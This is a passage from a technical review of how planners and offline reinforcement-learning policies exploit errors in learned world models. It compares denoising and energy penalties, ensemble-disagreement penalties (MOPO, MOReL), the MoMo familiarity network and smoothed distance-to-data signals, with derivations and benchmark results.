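Seo and Bajcsy's optimiser searched for disasters, whereas planners more usually search for high reward. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) tested a density signal against this more usual search in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*. They describe planning with a learned model as an adversarial attack by the agent on its own model, and note that a more efficient optimiser is more likely to exploit the model's errors. They suspect that this is why few people planned with gradients at the time, even though gradients work so well for training the models.

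### A production increase in a simulated reactor

Their opening demonstration uses a simulated chemical plant, a control benchmark that N. Lawrence Ricker published in 1993. A single vessel receives two feeds, one of pure substance A and one of A, B and C mixed. A and C react in the vapour to form the product, D, which collects as a liquid. Three valves control the two feeds and a stream that vents gas. The task is to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour as quickly as possible while keeping the pressure below 3,000 kPa, the level at which the plant shuts down. (The paper's main text prints the limit as 300 kPa, which must be a slip, because the planner's own pressure target was 2,850 kPa.)

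Ricker's solution was a set of PI controllers, feedback loops that adjust a valve according to the current error and the error accumulated over time. Boney's group ran these controllers with randomly changing targets for about half a million time steps. They used the resulting data to train a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to predict the plant's ten measurements. Their planner then chose valve settings for the next 30 hours, or 300 steps, a total of 900 numbers. It started from the settings the PI controllers would have used and changed them over 10,000 iterations of Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, to bring the predicted production rate, pressure and vented gas close to their targets.

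Without a penalty, the planned valve settings jumped abruptly. When the group applied them to the simulated plant without correcting them during the run, the measurements diverged far from the world model's predictions and the pressure exceeded its limit. This happened despite half a million steps of data, perhaps because all the data came from a plant under feedback control. In such data the valves always respond to the measurements, and a plan fixed 30 hours ahead breaks that relationship. If so, the failure was partly a causal Goodhart effect as well as an extrapolation error.

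With the penalty, the same optimiser found a plan that brought the plant's measurements to their targets in about ten hours, much faster than the PI controllers, and the predictions stayed close to the actual measurements. The density signal covered valve settings and measurements together over five successive steps, so it could in principle detect a valve movement that did not fit the measurements around it.

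The penalised plan passed a severe test, a search of 10,000 iterations over 900 numbers. But this was one plan for one task, and the paper shows the outcome only as plots.

### From a denoiser to a penalty

The penalty starts from the log-density of the whole planned trajectory. That would be hard to learn for hundreds of steps at once, so Boney and colleagues replace it with a sum over short, overlapping windows:

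G_reg = G + α Σ_τ log p(x_τ),

where G is the predicted return, x_τ is a window of successive observations and actions, and α does the same job as λ. The sum only measures local familiarity. A reactor window covers about half an hour, so a series of ordinary half-hours in an order that no recorded run contains would cost nothing extra, although a world model with a memory might well be wrong about it.

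A gradient-based planner needs only the slope of log p, and a denoiser supplies an estimate of that slope. Take an input x from the data and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to get y. The density of the noisy inputs is

p_σ(y) = ∫ p(x) N(y; x, σ²I) dx,

where N(y; x, σ²I) is the Gaussian density at y with mean x. Differentiating the Gaussian with respect to y brings down a factor of (x − y)/σ²:

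∇p_σ(y) = (1/σ²) ∫ (x − y) p(x) N(y; x, σ²I) dx.

Dividing both sides by p_σ(y) turns the integral into an average over all the clean inputs that could have produced y, weighted by how probable they are:

σ² ∇ log p_σ(y) = E[x | y] − y.

The denoiser g with the smallest squared error is the one that returns exactly this average, E[x | y]. Therefore

g(y) − y = σ² ∇ log p_σ(y).

An ideal denoiser therefore corrects an input in the direction in which the log-density of the noisy data rises fastest. Suppose the clean data follow a one-dimensional standard normal distribution and σ = 0.5. The best guess for the clean value is then 0.8y, so an input of 2 gets a correction of −0.4. The noisy data have a variance of 1.25, so the slope of their log-density at 2 is −2/1.25 = −1.6. Multiplying this slope by σ² = 0.25 also gives −0.4.

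The planner can therefore add α(g(x_τ) − x_τ) to the slope for each window and carry it back to the actions through the world model, without ever computing p. (The constant σ² disappears into α.) In software, a programmer obtains this by subtracting ‖g(x_τ) − x_τ‖² from the return and telling the program to treat g(x_τ) as a constant when it differentiates, a device known as a stop-gradient. The group tried this and saw no benefit over differentiating the whole expression, so their experiments use the simpler version,

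G − α Σ_τ ‖g(x_τ) − x_τ‖².

This penalty differs from −log p. By the identity above, an ideal denoiser's squared error is σ⁴ times the squared slope of the log-density, which is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. Suppose half the data lie at −1 and half at +1, and σ = 0.3. Noisy data are about 130 times rarer at the midpoint than at either cluster, so −log p_σ is almost 5 higher there. But the best guess for a noisy input of 0 is the average of −1 and +1, which is also 0, so the denoiser leaves the input unchanged and the penalty is zero.

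The penalty in this example peaks at a value of 0.62, at points about 0.17 either side of the midpoint. A planner that differentiates the whole expression and gets closer to the midpoint than that will move to the midpoint, whereas one that uses the stop-gradient will move out towards the nearer cluster. If the world model is wrong at the midpoint, where it has no data, the first planner is drawn into a blind spot even though the denoiser is perfect. Boney and colleagues mention a realistic case in a different context, where a runner can step with the left foot or the right, but trying both at once does not work. They do not discuss what their penalty would be in that case.

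### Gradient planning and CEM on a six-jointed runner

The main numerical test uses Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six controllable joints that earns reward for forward speed. The group used PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), a method by Kurtland Chua and colleagues, as the world model. PETS trains several networks, samples trajectories through them and scores an action sequence by its average predicted return. Averaging dilutes an error that only one network makes, but PETS does not penalize disagreement between the networks. The experiment adds a density penalty to PETS but does not compare density and ensemble penalties.

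The group trained three PETS models for 300 episodes each, then ran five episodes per model with each of four planners, which replanned after every action.

| Planner | Average return without penalty | Average return with denoising penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 10,955 ± 2,865 | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Adam | Failed, no figure | 12,796 ± 2,716 |

Without the penalty, Adam chose actions that drove the simulator into unstable states. Adding the penalty made Adam do better than unpenalised CEM, and this improvement is the strongest result in the table. The penalty also raised CEM's return by 18%, but that gain is less certain. The 15 episodes share only three trained models, and the gain is about 1.8 standard errors if the spreads are standard deviations over those episodes.

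The contrast between the unpenalised planners may arise because gradient-based planning exploits errors more readily than CEM, but the table can't separate this from the advantage CEM gained by collecting the training data. Whenever CEM exploited an error during those 300 episodes, the real outcome went into the dataset and the next round of training could correct the model. The errors Adam tends to exploit had no such chance to be corrected.

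Plots of single plans, made with models trained on only five episodes, agree with the table. In Half-cheetah, the rewards predicted for Adam's plans rose far above the rewards the actions earned, and the penalty removed most of the gap. The gap was smaller with CEM. Tian and colleagues cite the paper for an example of a plan whose real return dropped as the search went on while the world model's predicted return stayed high. In Cartpole, where the agent swings up and balances a pole on a cart, the planners found nothing to exploit and the penalty made little difference.

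Boney and colleagues attribute this to the size of the action space, since Cartpole has one control and Half-cheetah has six. Their other tasks don't fit that explanation. Reacher and Pusher, in which a robot arm reaches for a position or pushes an object, have seven controls each, yet all the methods they compared performed about equally in Pusher. The reward may matter more. Reacher, Pusher and Cartpole score the agent by its distance from a target, so a model error can't make a prediction better than a distance of zero. Half-cheetah rewards speed, and a world model can predict almost any speed. The reactor is an exception, because the planner exploited its model even though the score was a distance, but its plan was also about ten times as long as the others.

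When the group trained agents from scratch, with one network in place of the ensemble, the penalty helped Half-cheetah find an effective running gait within a couple of episodes. Improvement stopped after about ten episodes, well short of what PETS eventually reached. The group attributes this to the penalty discouraging exploration, and adding random noise to the chosen actions did raise later returns. These agents also retrained both the world model and the denoiser after every episode. If an agent entered a blind spot, it would collect data there, and retraining on that data might remove the blind spot before the next episode. An offline agent can't collect new data, so success in these runs is weak evidence of how well the penalty would work with a fixed dataset.

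### Does modelling the gradient protect the penalty?

Boney's group acknowledge that a flexible density network will have its own weaknesses for the planner to exploit, but they claim, without proof, that denoisers are an exception. They write that a denoiser will also be inaccurate but that "planning will not exploit" the inaccuracies, because a denoiser explicitly models the gradient of the log-density and most density models do not.

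The idea behind the claim is sensible, because a density model can be almost right about log p and badly wrong about its slope. For example, adding 0.01 sin(1000x) to the true log-density changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10, and a planner that follows the slope may get stuck in one of the ripples. Training on the slope penalises such ripples directly. In *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue similarly for planning with a learned slope, though they acknowledge that the guarantees they prove for exact distance to the data no longer hold once a network approximates that distance.

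However, the planners in the experiments did not use the slope that the denoiser had learned. Adam followed the derivative of the whole squared error,

∇‖g(x) − x‖² = 2 (J_g(x) − I)ᵀ (g(x) − x),

where J_g is the matrix of the denoiser's own derivatives. Training makes the denoiser's output accurate on noisy data but does not check J_g, so ripples can come back through this factor. CEM, which uses no derivatives, only compared the sizes of the denoising errors. The argument about gradients therefore cannot explain why the penalty helped CEM.

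The experiment would have been closer to the argument if it had used a stop-gradient. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) describes a planner that applies one to the world model. It follows derivatives with respect to the actions but blocks those with respect to the model's input states, so that the optimiser cannot exploit the model's erratic responses to small changes in a state. The drawback is that the planner's state updates no longer follow the gradient of any single objective.

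Even the learned slope is reliable only near the data. In the Half-cheetah runs that trained from scratch with CEM, the denoiser received 19 observation values and six action values, with noise of 0.1 on each. This noise moves a recorded input by about 0.1 × √25 = 0.5, and hardly ever by as much as 1. At a distance of 5 from the data, the denoiser is extrapolating. If it returns such an input nearly unchanged, the penalty is close to zero. The network could do this, since its hidden layers have 200 units each, enough to copy 25 numbers. Denoising theory doesn't rule it out, because the identity linking a denoiser's output to the slope of the log density holds for an ideal denoiser, and training approaches that ideal only where noisy examples exist.

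The group compares its denoiser with "most other density models" but reports results for only one, a Gaussian that treats every state and action variable as independent. On Half-cheetah, this Gaussian helped Adam in the first few episodes but then consistently led it to a poor local optimum, which the group attributes to a bad fit. It was bound to be a poor guide to running, because it ignores every relationship between the joints and rates the average pose with the average action as the most familiar input. Its failure shows that a crude density model makes a poor penalty, but not whether planners would exploit a flexible one, such as a normalizing flow, more than a denoiser. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer asked why the group had not chosen a variational autoencoder, a Gaussian mixture or a kernel density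 estimate. After reading the reply, the reviewer still wanted experiments to justify the claims.

The amount of search also matters. In the Half-cheetah runs from scratch, CEM used five iterations per replanning round and Adam used ten. Each round starts from the previous plan, and an action can stay in a 30-step plan for 30 rounds, so Adam may have adjusted an action up to 300 times before the agent carried it out. That is still far fewer than the 10,000 iterations used for the reactor. The group did not report how the true return changed as a penalised planner ran more iterations, which would show whether its resistance to exploitation lasts.

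### Replacing the denoising error with an energy

In a follow-up from the same year, *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019) acknowledge that denoising error does not measure density, so using it with CEM had been inaccurate. They replace it with an energy E, a single number defined by p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Familiar inputs have low energy. Z is the same for every plan, so the planner can leave it out.

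A network outputs E, and training makes its slope do the denoising. For clean inputs x and noisy versions y, it minimises

Σ ‖x − y + σ² ∇E(y)‖².

At the minimum, −σ²∇E(y) equals the ideal denoiser's correction, so the slope of E is minus the slope of log p_σ. The planner subtracts αE for each predicted transition (a state, an action and the next state). In the example with data at −1 and +1, the energy is higher at the midpoint than at either cluster, so the false zero disappears. But the planner is still pulled towards the densest point, even in many dimensions, where that point lies far from every sample.

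In the follow-up, Boney and colleagues also say that earlier work found direct estimates of the slope were not robust in practice. This is hard to reconcile with the original claim, which relied on the denoiser modelling the slope directly. In a small test on 1,000 samples from a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, both networks gave reasonable estimates of the slope, and the energy network's was smoother.

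On the PETS models for Half-cheetah, CEM with the energy penalty scored 13,052 ± 2,814. The paper calls this the best result, but it beat CEM with the denoising penalty by only 85 points, a difference far too small to be meaningful when the spreads are about 3,000. The runs from scratch favour the energy penalty more clearly. Planning with this penalty performed well on Half-cheetah after 20,000 time steps, or less than 17 minutes of experience, and Ant, a four-legged walker with eight joints, learned to walk reasonably in 4,000. As before, PETS did better on Half-cheetah in the long run. The results were sensitive to the noise level, the weight α and the number of training passes. On both tasks, the researchers reduced the number of passes as episodes accumulated to avoid overfitting the stored data.

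All these runs used CEM with five iterations, or seven for Ant, so the follow-up did not test the energy network against stronger optimisation than the denoiser had faced. Neither paper describes a search for inputs where the penalty is low and the world model is badly wrong. Agrawal and colleagues later used a related search to repair a world model instead of penalising it. They shifted recorded latent states and actions slightly in the direction that most increased the model's prediction error, then trained the model on the results. A search that also kept the denoising error low would test the claim about denoisers directly.

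## Ensemble penalties in offline reinforcement learning, and errors that all members share

Boney's group based their penalty on a density model, whereas two 2020 papers on offline reinforcement learning used the ensemble of world models itself. *MOPO* (Yu and colleagues) penalized the policy when the models' predictions were uncertain, and *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues) ended a rollout when the ensemble members disagreed too much.

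### A price on predicted variance and a limit on disagreement

Every member of MOPO's ensemble outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state and the reward, with a mean μᵢ and a spread Σᵢ. The penalised reward is

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖_F,

where r̂ is the average predicted reward and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A randomly chosen member generates each step of a rollout, and the member with the largest spread sets the penalty. Using the average spread instead made no real difference on the one task where Yu's group tried both.

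The formula uses each network's estimate of its own error, which is reasonable near the data because of how the networks are trained. Suppose a network's prediction typically misses the recorded value by r for some kind of input. Maximum-likelihood training picks the variance v that minimises ½ log v + r²/(2v). The minimum is at v = r², so the predicted standard deviation, √v, equals the typical miss. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* that most experiments use deterministic simulators, which have no noise to predict. There the predicted spread mainly lets a network of limited capacity give up precision in some states. Away from the data, no recorded values constrain v, and the network extrapolates its error estimate as it does its prediction.

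MOReL compares the members with each other. Its measure is the largest distance between any two predictions,

disc(s, a) = max_{i,j} ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖₂.

If disc exceeds a threshold, the world model moves the agent into an artificial state called HALT, where it stays and receives a reward of −κ at every step. Disagreement below the threshold carries no penalty.

Kidambi et al. prove a bound for an idealised version of their method, which classes a state-action pair as known only if the world model's total variation error there is certain to be at most α. If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max and the distribution of starting states is known, a policy's value in the pessimistic model exceeds its true value by at most 2γR_max α/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the bound is about 20 when α = 0.001 and 198 when α = 0.01, while the full range of possible returns is 200. Since α must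 cover every pair classed as known, a single blind spot with an error near 1 makes the bound useless. The practical version cannot certify α, so it uses ensemble disagreement as a proxy for model error.

Its results were much better than one would expect from that bound. Without the threshold, the same policy search often began well but deteriorated after a few hundred updates on three of the four simulated robots, which suggested the policy was exploiting the world model. With the threshold, true returns rose almost steadily, and the policy's value in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded its true value. If large blind spots had been easy to reach, the pessimistic value should have risen well above the true one. However, the plots cover only data from partly trained policies, and the −κ penalty lowers the pessimistic value, which could hide modest overestimates.

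### How a shared error cancels

Let T(s, a) be the true next state, and write each member's prediction as

fᵢ = T + b + eᵢ,

where b is the average error of the ensemble and eᵢ is whatever member i adds to it, so that the eᵢ sum to zero. Then

fᵢ − fⱼ = eᵢ − eⱼ and fᵢ − f̄ = eᵢ.

The shared part b has dropped out of both. A signal built from these differences has the same value whether b is zero or enormous. The average squared error splits the same way:

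(1/N) Σ ‖fᵢ − T‖² = ‖b‖² + (1/N) Σ ‖eᵢ‖².

Disagreement measures the second term and contains no information about the first, unless the two happen to rise and fall together.

Suppose five members predict a joint's speed as 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, but the true speed is 4.0. The average prediction is 2.0, so its error is b = −2.0. The standard deviation of the predictions is √(0.02/5), or about 0.06, and MOReL's measure is 0.2. The average squared error is 4.004, and disagreement accounts for 0.004 of that, or about 0.1%.

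In a deterministic environment, one version of Yu's proof requires u to be at least as large as the distance between the predicted and the true next state. That distance is 2.0 for the average prediction, but the prediction furthest from the average deviates by only 0.1. Multiplying λ by twenty would make the penalty large enough here, but twenty times too large wherever it was already right. If the members agreed exactly, the penalty would be zero for any value of λ.

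MOPO's penalty doesn't cancel b in the same way. If the dataset contains many such inputs with the correct speed of 4.0, and the networks are too small to fit them, each member's predicted spread will grow to about 2.0, the size of the error. If it contains none, the predicted spread could be anything.

Penalising disagreement also changes the mix of errors that remain. Suppose 100 candidate plans look attractive because of errors peculiar to one ensemble member, and five because of errors that all members share. If the penalty eliminates 95 of the 100 and none of the five, it removes most of the false plans, but shared errors now account for half of those left, up from less than one in twenty.

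### Where shared errors come from

Kidambi's four networks have the same architecture and training data, and differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training batches. Lutter's ensembles vary in the same two ways. Disagreement therefore shows how sensitive a prediction is to those two choices, and any error with another cause can be part of b.

Gaps in the data are the most obvious cause of errors that all members share. If a robot never touches a wall in the training data, every member may predict that it will keep moving through one. Lutter and colleagues saw a similar result in a task of swinging a ball into a cup, where some plans passed the ball through the top of the cup.

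Noise in the data can also produce a shared error. Suppose 25 recordings of the same transition each carry random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their average is typically wrong by 0.2, and five networks that fit all 25 recordings will agree on that wrong average. With bootstrapping, each network instead trains on its own random resample of the recordings. Their predictions will then scatter by about 0.2, so their disagreement becomes a fair estimate of the error. Bootstrapping exposes errors caused by a small sample, but not errors caused by gaps in the dataset, because every resample has those gaps too.

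The recorded next states, which serve as labels, can be wrong. If a speed sensor never reads above 2.0, all members will learn to predict 2.0 for a joint moving at 4.0. They will fit the records perfectly, so their predicted variances will also be small, and the input will look familiar under a density signal. Collecting more data with the same sensor will only strengthen the members' agreement.

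A network's architecture affects its predictions beyond the data. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration*, cite earlier work which found that models built from fully connected networks can extrapolate only linearly. Suppose air resistance grows with the square of speed, and the data stop at a speed of 1, where the resistance is 1 and its slope is 2. At a speed of 2 the true resistance is 4, but a straight line from the edge of the data gives 3. Networks with slightly different slopes, say from 1.9 to 2.1, would predict between 2.9 and 3.1. All of them would underestimate the resistance and make fast running look easier than it is.

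The members also share a training objective. Lutter's group found that ensembles of deterministic networks planned better when trained on errors over three to five predicted steps instead of one. Single-step training had probably left the ensembles with weaknesses that varying the starting weights did not remove.

### Testing penalties on states that exploiting policies reach

The algebra shows that disagreement can miss any shared error, but not how often this happens. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well six penalties matched the true errors of world models for Half-cheetah and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They included the penalties from MOPO and MOReL. They also tested the ensemble variance,

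(1/N) Σ (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ̄²,

which adds the average variance that the members predict to the variance of their mean predictions. The ensemble standard deviation is its square root. In the example of the five speeds, with a predicted spread of 0.05 from each member, it would be about 0.08, still far below the error of 2.0.

The remaining two penalties depend more on the exact shape of the predicted distributions. Log-likelihood variance is the variance, across members, of the log-probability they assign to a next state sampled from one of them. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues devised it for world models with latent states. The leave-one-out penalty is the KL divergence between one member's Gaussian and the combined Gaussian of the others.

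In one test, the group trained world models on one dataset and measured the penalties on data collected by other policies. In the other, they looked for errors that a search would find. They trained policies inside the world model for 500 iterations with no penalty, then picked the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their true returns. They rolled these policies out in the world model, set the real simulator to each state visited, applied the same action and compared the two next states. The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared prediction error, averaged over datasets. The correlation is 1 if the penalty ranks inputs in the same order as their errors, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

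| Penalty | Half-cheetah, other datasets | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise difference (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
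| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

On Half-cheetah, the rank correlation between penalty and error fell by about 0.2 for all four of the better penalties on the states that exploiting policies reached. If the penalty and the error behaved like two correlated normal variables, a rank correlation of 0.82 would mean that, for two random inputs, the one with the larger error gets the larger penalty 81% of the time. At 0.6, the figure would be 71%. The correlations did not fall in this way on Hopper. Shared errors could explain the drop on Half-cheetah, but so could a narrower range of errors among the states visited, which tends to lower a correlation even if the penalty is no worse a signal of error.

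These policies were trained without a penalty, so training did not push them toward states where the penalty was too low. The correlation might be even lower on the states that a policy trained on r − λu reaches.

Lu and colleagues also tested how well the penalties detect unusually large errors. A randomly chosen step from the worst 1% by prediction error had a higher ensemble variance than a randomly chosen step from the rest about 93% of the time. The penalties were worse at detecting inputs far from the data. For the 10% of inputs farthest from their nearest recorded input, the figure was 78%, compared with 90% for the 10% with the largest prediction errors.

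An ensemble can give a low penalty to an input far from any recorded data. Lu's group consider this a possible strength, because a policy can learn from unfamiliar states that the world model predicts correctly. But they suggest it happens because neural networks sometimes give inputs that are far apart nearly the same internal representation. A network that represents an unfamiliar state like a familiar one will predict whatever usually follows the familiar state. If every member does this with the same two states, they all make the same error.

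The paper's opening illustration, the most favourable to ensembles, is a 100-step Hopper rollout in which ensemble variance followed the true prediction error more closely than the other penalties shown. The error rose and fell in spikes rather than growing steadily as the rollout moved away from the data. This is a single rollout chosen as an example, but the high Hopper correlations in the table agree with it.

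A better correlation might not raise returns much. In an appendix to *MOPO*, Yu and colleagues replaced the penalty with the world model's true prediction error, which they could compute in the simulator and which has no blind spots. On a Half-cheetah dataset, this raised the average return by 9%, from 6,406 to 6,984. On a task where the robot had to jump although all its data came from running, the average return was 3,819 with the true error and 4,017 with MOPO's own penalty, a difference within the usual variation between runs. It was 3,577 with a disagreement penalty, and with no penalty it fell to −981 and varied wildly. So blind spots seem to have reduced these agents' returns only slightly, at least at the penalty weights used. The world model in these runs was still imperfect, and MOPO's collapse under a perfect one has a different cause.

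### More members, and more varied ones

Adding members makes it much less likely that they will all make the same error by coincidence. Suppose each member independently has a 20% chance of making a particular error at some input, and there is also a 1% chance that a common cause makes them all err together. The probability that all N members make the error is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2ᴺ, which is 21% for one member, 1.8% for three, 1.03% for five and 1.00% for ten. Adding more members cannot bring it below 1%.

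Switching between ensemble members at random seems to stop a policy from relying on the mistakes of any one of them, even when disagreement carries no penalty. In Yu's appendix, an algorithm with no penalty averaged 5,598 on the Half-cheetah dataset with an ensemble and 2,247 with a single network. On the jumping task, it averaged 2,971 with an ensemble and −69 with a single network. Each average is from three runs, and the results varied widely.

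Lutter's group planned with CEM, scoring each candidate by its average return over the members, again without a penalty. Larger ensembles achieved higher returns. With deterministic networks, the return doubled in the ball-and-cup task and rose by up to 20% in the other tasks, and networks that predicted a variance improved more. The group did not vary the ensemble size for their hardest task, a simulated humanoid. Both types of ensemble failed at that task, and the planner found action sequences that made the humanoid float in mid-air. Since a plan had to score well on average, this could be a shared error, but a few members that greatly overestimated the return could also have raised the average.

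Larger ensembles did not reliably improve the penalty. When Lu and colleagues varied the number of members, its correlation with true error sometimes rose and sometimes fell, depending on the robot, the dataset and the penalty. Penalties that take a maximum also grow as members are added. If predictions are normally distributed, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 2.1 standard deviations with four members, 2.7 with seven and 3.5 with fifteen. A threshold set for four members would therefore stop far more rollouts with fifteen, even though the predictions were no less accurate. The ensemble standard deviation and variance changed much less.

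None of these studies separates b from eᵢ. None varies the data sources, sensors or architectures across members while keeping the number of members fixed, which would directly test whether diversity reduces shared error. Bootstrapping should help when the error comes from a small noisy sample, but the simulators are deterministic, so noise causes little of the error in these benchmarks. Members with different architectures might extrapolate differently, and their disagreement could then expose the error in the air-resistance example, but they would all still learn from the sensor that stops at 2.0. The evidence supports using a few members, but doesn't show that a larger or more varied ensemble removes the remaining blind spots.

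### Heavier penalties and longer rollouts

If blind spots like plan B's were the main problem in these tasks, raising λ would not help much. Lu and colleagues found that much larger penalties often did help, together with longer rollouts. MOPO set λ and the rollout length each to 1 or 5. Lu and colleagues searched automatically over values of λ up to 100, rollouts of up to 50 steps, ensembles of up to 15 members, and the six penalties.

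They used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Over twelve datasets, the tuned agents averaged 65.2, compared with 34.2 for their own runs of MOPO. The search selected the ensemble standard deviation for six datasets, the ensemble variance for three and MOPO's penalty for three. On a Hopper dataset from a half-trained policy, it selected λ = 37 and rollouts of 42 steps, and the score rose from 17.3 to 69.3.

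Longer rollouts give errors more chances to occur, but the errors came in spikes, so a policy could often pass through one and return to accurate predictions, provided that the penalty flagged the spike. The long rollouts would probably not have worked so well if the penalty had regularly missed the largest errors. All four settings changed at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one. The tuning also seems to have relied on returns from the real simulator, because the paper's conclusion mentions future evaluation methods that would not need them. An engineer with only a fixed dataset could not select settings that way, and might keep one that lets the policy exploit a blind spot. With the same configuration for all twelve datasets (20-step rollouts and an automatically adjusted λ), the average was 49.0, still 43% above MOPO.

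The penalties from 2020 remain in use. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a framework that can combine MOPO's penalty and MOReL's pessimistic model with other policy training methods. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) observes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the dataset contains it.

In MOPO's original results on a Hopper dataset that mixes expert and weaker behaviour, MOPO scored 23.7, while simply imitating the data scored 111.9. When Lu's group kept MOPO's penalty formula but used twelve ensemble members, λ = 39 and rollouts of 43 steps, the score rose to 105.8. The penalty signal contained enough information to learn a good policy from this dataset, so the original low score is more likely due to the settings, particularly λ, than to the policy finding a blind spot where the penalty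 was badly wrong.

### One world model and a familiarity network

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt object to ensembles for a different reason. Ensemble estimates vary greatly in scale between datasets, which forces designers to retune the penalty for each one. Shared errors are not part of their complaint. Their method, MoMo, uses a single world model and takes its uncertainty from a separate Morse network, which converts a state and action into a vector g(s, a) and scores its familiarity as

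M(s, a) = exp(−k ‖g(s, a) − t‖²).

Here t is a fixed target and k sets how quickly familiarity fades. Training moves recorded state-action pairs towards t, where M = 1, and pushes random actions in recorded states away from it, so −log M is a density signal. MoMo adds log M to the policy's objective and to its estimates of future value. This is called anti-exploration because it reverses the usual bonus for trying unfamiliar things.

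MoMo also multiplies the values of M along each rollout and stops the rollout when the product falls below a threshold, which is 0.95 on the locomotion tasks. Since −log 0.95 is about 0.051 and k is 1, the product stays above 0.95 for five steps that each land 0.1 away from the target, and a sixth such step ends the rollout. Unlike MOReL, MoMo adds no extra penalty when a rollout stops.

On the same twelve kinds of D4RL dataset, MoMo averaged 80.9 with the same settings throughout, and was the best method or within one standard deviation of the best on nine of them. MOReL averaged 64.4. But MOBILE, a newer method that penalises uncertainty in the estimated values of the states its ensemble predicts, averaged 78.9, so this comparison gives little reason to prefer a density signal to an ensemble. A version of MoMo with no world model averaged 73.1, so most of the score did not depend on keeping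 rollouts out of blind spots. The scores come from different papers and are not fully reliable. For example, the table lists 111.9 for MOPO on the mixed Hopper dataset, but in the original paper that was the imitation score, and MOPO scored 23.7.

The Morse network may have blind spots too. Its training contrasts recorded actions with random ones, but only in recorded states, so it includes no unfamiliar states. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt acknowledge that the network extrapolates poorly to such states, and they rely on stopping rollouts early to avoid them. But the stopping rule uses the same M as the penalty, so both fail if the network places an unfamiliar state close to t.

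Training constrains g to change by at most roughly one unit for each unit of change in the input. For an input at distance d from a recorded input that g maps to t, this keeps −log M at or below about kd². The constraint prevents very large penalties close to the data, but it doesn't set a minimum penalty far from the data, which protection against blind spots would require.

When the group lowered the stopping threshold from 0.95 towards 0.80, letting rollouts stray further, performance fell across the datasets they tested. Those runs still used the log M penalty, so the penalty alone did not make up for the worse predictions. MoMo also loses the clearest benefit ensembles showed, because its single world model has no other members to average out its individual errors.

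## A direct comparison of density gradients and ensemble disagreement

MoMo differs from its rivals in many ways besides its uncertainty signal, so its benchmark scores can't show which kind of signal is easier to exploit. Suh and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, solving the same penalised planning problem with different choices of u, either a density signal based on distance to the data or the variance of an ensemble's predictions. They also varied the planner, using Adam for some runs and CEM for others.

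### Smoothed distance to data

The simplest form of their density signal is half the squared distance from an input x, a state and action taken together, to the nearest of N recorded inputs xᵢ. Its slope jumps wherever the nearest record changes, which is awkward for a gradient-based planner, so the group smoothed it:

d_σ²(x) = −σ² log Σᵢ exp( −‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ² ) + C.

Here σ sets the amount of smoothing, and the constant C keeps the result positive. When C is zero, the smoothed value is never above the exact value and at most σ² log N below it, so it approaches the exact value as σ shrinks.

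This distance is also a log-density. If one picks a record at random and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the result has the density

p_σ(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ N(x; xᵢ, σ²I).

Multiplying the log-density of the noised data by −σ² gives the formula for d_σ², apart from terms that do not depend on x. Minimising smoothed distance is therefore the same as maximising this log-density, and an ideal denoiser estimates its gradient.

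When σ is small, this density does not draw a planner into the empty centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian. For a million samples from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, d_σ² is lower at a typical recorded sample than at the centre when σ is below about 6. A larger σ blurs the samples together, and d_σ² becomes lower at the centre.

The first claim that Suh and colleagues prove is what they call data stability. The slope of the smoothed distance is

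∇d_σ²(x) = x − Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ,

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are largest for the nearest records. Gradient descent thus moves x towards a weighted average of the data. As σ shrinks, almost all the weight shifts to the single nearest record, and descent from a random start ends there.

Suppose the only records are at −1 and +1. The low points of the smoothed distance then satisfy x = tanh(x/σ²). When σ is 1 or more, the only solution is 0, halfway between the records. At σ = 0.9 the low points are at about ±0.70, and at σ = 0.5 they are at ±0.999. An optimiser that starts with a large σ and lowers it in stages has a smooth landscape early on and still finishes at a record.

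The proof covers descent on the distance alone, for an x that can move freely in every direction. A planner also follows the reward, and it controls only the actions, while the world model determines the states. The proof does not rule out a local minimum of the total distance along a rollout where no step coincides with any record.

### A bound on the hidden error

The second claim concerns how far the signal can understate the world model's error. Let e(x) be that error, x_c the record nearest to x, and L a Lipschitz constant for e, meaning the most that the error can change per unit of distance. Then

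e(x) ≤ e(x_c) + L ‖x − x_c‖,

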